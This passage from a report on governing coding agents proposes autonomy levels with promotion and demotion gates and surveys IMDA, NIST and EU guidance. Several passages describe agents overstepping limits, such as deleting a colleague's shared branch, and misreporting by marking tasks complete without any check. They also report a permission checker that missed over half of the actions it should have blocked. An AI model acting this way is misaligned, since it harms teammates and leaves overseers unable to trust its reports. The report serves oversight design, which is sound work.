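An agent moves up to the next level of autonomy when its results meet the requirements for that level. It moves down automatically if a measure exceeds its limit in a repeated test or in real use. For example, a new model might return unchecked work more often than the old one.

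This is a proposal, and its data come from 45 sessions by one developer using one product. In an estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which agents edited code, no independent check followed the last edit. Only 42.2% of the tasks that agents marked complete after an edit had any proof, below the 95% needed for L3. Khan and Kumar K S place current practice at L1. Their prototype only observes agents and cannot enforce a level. It also detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test still counts as proof.

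Automatic demotion also needs enough data to avoid reacting to chance. Suppose an agent must return no more than 5% of its work unchecked, and its true rate is 4%. It would exceed the limit by chance in about 32% of 50-task tests and about 11% of 500-task tests. A company might accept some unnecessary demotions, because they usually do less harm than leaving a worse agent unsupervised. But if promotion and demotion use the same limit, the agent could be promoted and demoted repeatedly even though its behavior hasn't changed.

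Most of the gates measure whether someone or something has checked the agent's work, not whether its actions were authorised. An agent could delete a colleague's branch, confirm that the branch was gone, and count the task as verified. A company using the ladder would need to add gates for bypasses, such as a maximum miss rate on unclear requests and a maximum attack success rate, but could keep the same rule for promotion and demotion.

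### What official guidance requires

None of the official guidance examined here makes an agent's autonomy depend on a measured bypass rate. The framework from Singapore's IMDA is the most detailed, and it is advice to organisations. It treats greater autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside systems as factors that make errors more likely, and reversibility and the scope of an agent's actions as factors that affect how serious an error would be. It also adapts the levels from Feng and colleagues into a four-step scale of human involvement, but does not include their certificates.

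IMDA recommends testing agents before deployment to check whether they follow their procedures, use tools correctly and ask for approval when required. It advises repeating the tests on varied data, then introducing the agent gradually, perhaps starting with experienced users or low-risk systems. The January 2026 version sets no pass mark for these tests, and each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

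IMDA released version 1.5 in May with case studies. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by Rajah & Tann, a law firm that contributed to the update, describes the case that most closely links attack tests to autonomy. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and low-risk systems, with no external tools. During this phase, it tested the safeguards against potential attacks while preparing for a wider release. The summary does not mention an attack success rate that the agents had to meet.

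In the United States, NIST has been exploring possible standards, and in January 2026 it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST has also published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control their permissions, which may lead to a demonstration project. None of these documents places duties on companies that use agents.

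The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Khan and Kumar K S summarise Article 14 as requiring effective oversight, which includes being able to understand a system's outputs and decide not to use them. Their summary includes no maximum failure rate. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many everyday coding agents may fall outside the high-risk category.

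Companies therefore have to choose their own thresholds. The lack of an official number may be sensible for now, since published miss rates for a single checker differ so widely. But it lets two companies follow the same guidance and give the same agent very different amounts of freedom.

### Assigning levels to six tasks

The Singapore case studies describe how Dayos, a business automation company, sets its agent's autonomy by task. Dayos rates each type of IT request by the severity of its impact, whether the action is reversible, and whether a person could realistically oversee it. The agent resets passwords alone, with regular audits. It proposes fixes for moderate problems but needs approval to carry them out, and it cannot change permissions.

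Those three factors leave out some of the main causes of bypasses. A password reset is easy to reverse, but it could let an attacker into an employee's account if the attacker wrote the request. The example below therefore adds two factors, exposure to untrusted content and clarity of scope. It uses an invented software company and the user roles from Feng and colleagues. The levels are judgements and do not come from a standard.

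| Task | Reversible? | Blast radius | Untrusted content | Scope | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a named failing test in a private copy of the code | Yes | One folder | Little | Clear | Observer, inside a sandbox; a person reviews the finished change |
| Compare software libraries on the public web | Mostly | Outside websites | High | Fairly clear | Approver; no private data, and the agent stops at any access block |
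| Delete the user's own old branches from their computer | Usually | One person | Little | Fairly clear | Approver; a permission checker reviews each deletion |
| "Clean up old branches" on the shared server | With difficulty | The whole team | Little | Vague | Consultant; the agent lists branches and owners, and the user chooses |
| Reply to customers' emails | No | Customers | High | Fairly clear | Approver for every message; the agent only drafts |
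| Change the settings of a live database | Sometimes | Every customer | Little | Must be exact | Operator; the agent suggests changes, and an engineer makes them |

The company first sets the highest level of autonomy it will consider for an agent, based on whether the agent's actions can be undone and how much damage they could do. It then decides what access to remove based on the agent's exposure to untrusted content. The research agent gets no private data, while the email agent needs customer records and so cannot send messages by itself. Finally, the company checks whether the request identifies exactly what the agent may change. If it doesn't, the agent has to ask before it acts.

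Test results help in choosing between a checker and a person. For the shared branches, the relevant tests are those with unclear requests. In those tests, Claude Code's checker missed more than half of the actions it should have blocked, so it cannot take the user's place.

The company could change the task instead of waiting for a better checker. It could have the server keep deleted branches for 30 days so that mistakes are reversible. It could also make the scope clear with a standing rule that the agent may delete only branches that its user created and has already merged into the main code. In the tests by Yang's team, agents given a clear statement of scope stayed within it.

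Before raising the level, the company could test the agent on 60 different cleanup requests from its own records, using a copy of the server. If the agent made no out-of-scope deletions, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate on similar requests was below about 5%. That may be acceptable when anyone can restore a lost branch within 30 days, so the agent could move to the approver level, where a checker would review its deletions and a person would inspect a sample each week. If the agent made an out-of-scope deletion or the model version changed, the company would return the task to the consultant level until it had repeated the test. It would also return the task to that level if it stopped keeping deleted branches, even if the agent's test results had not changed.
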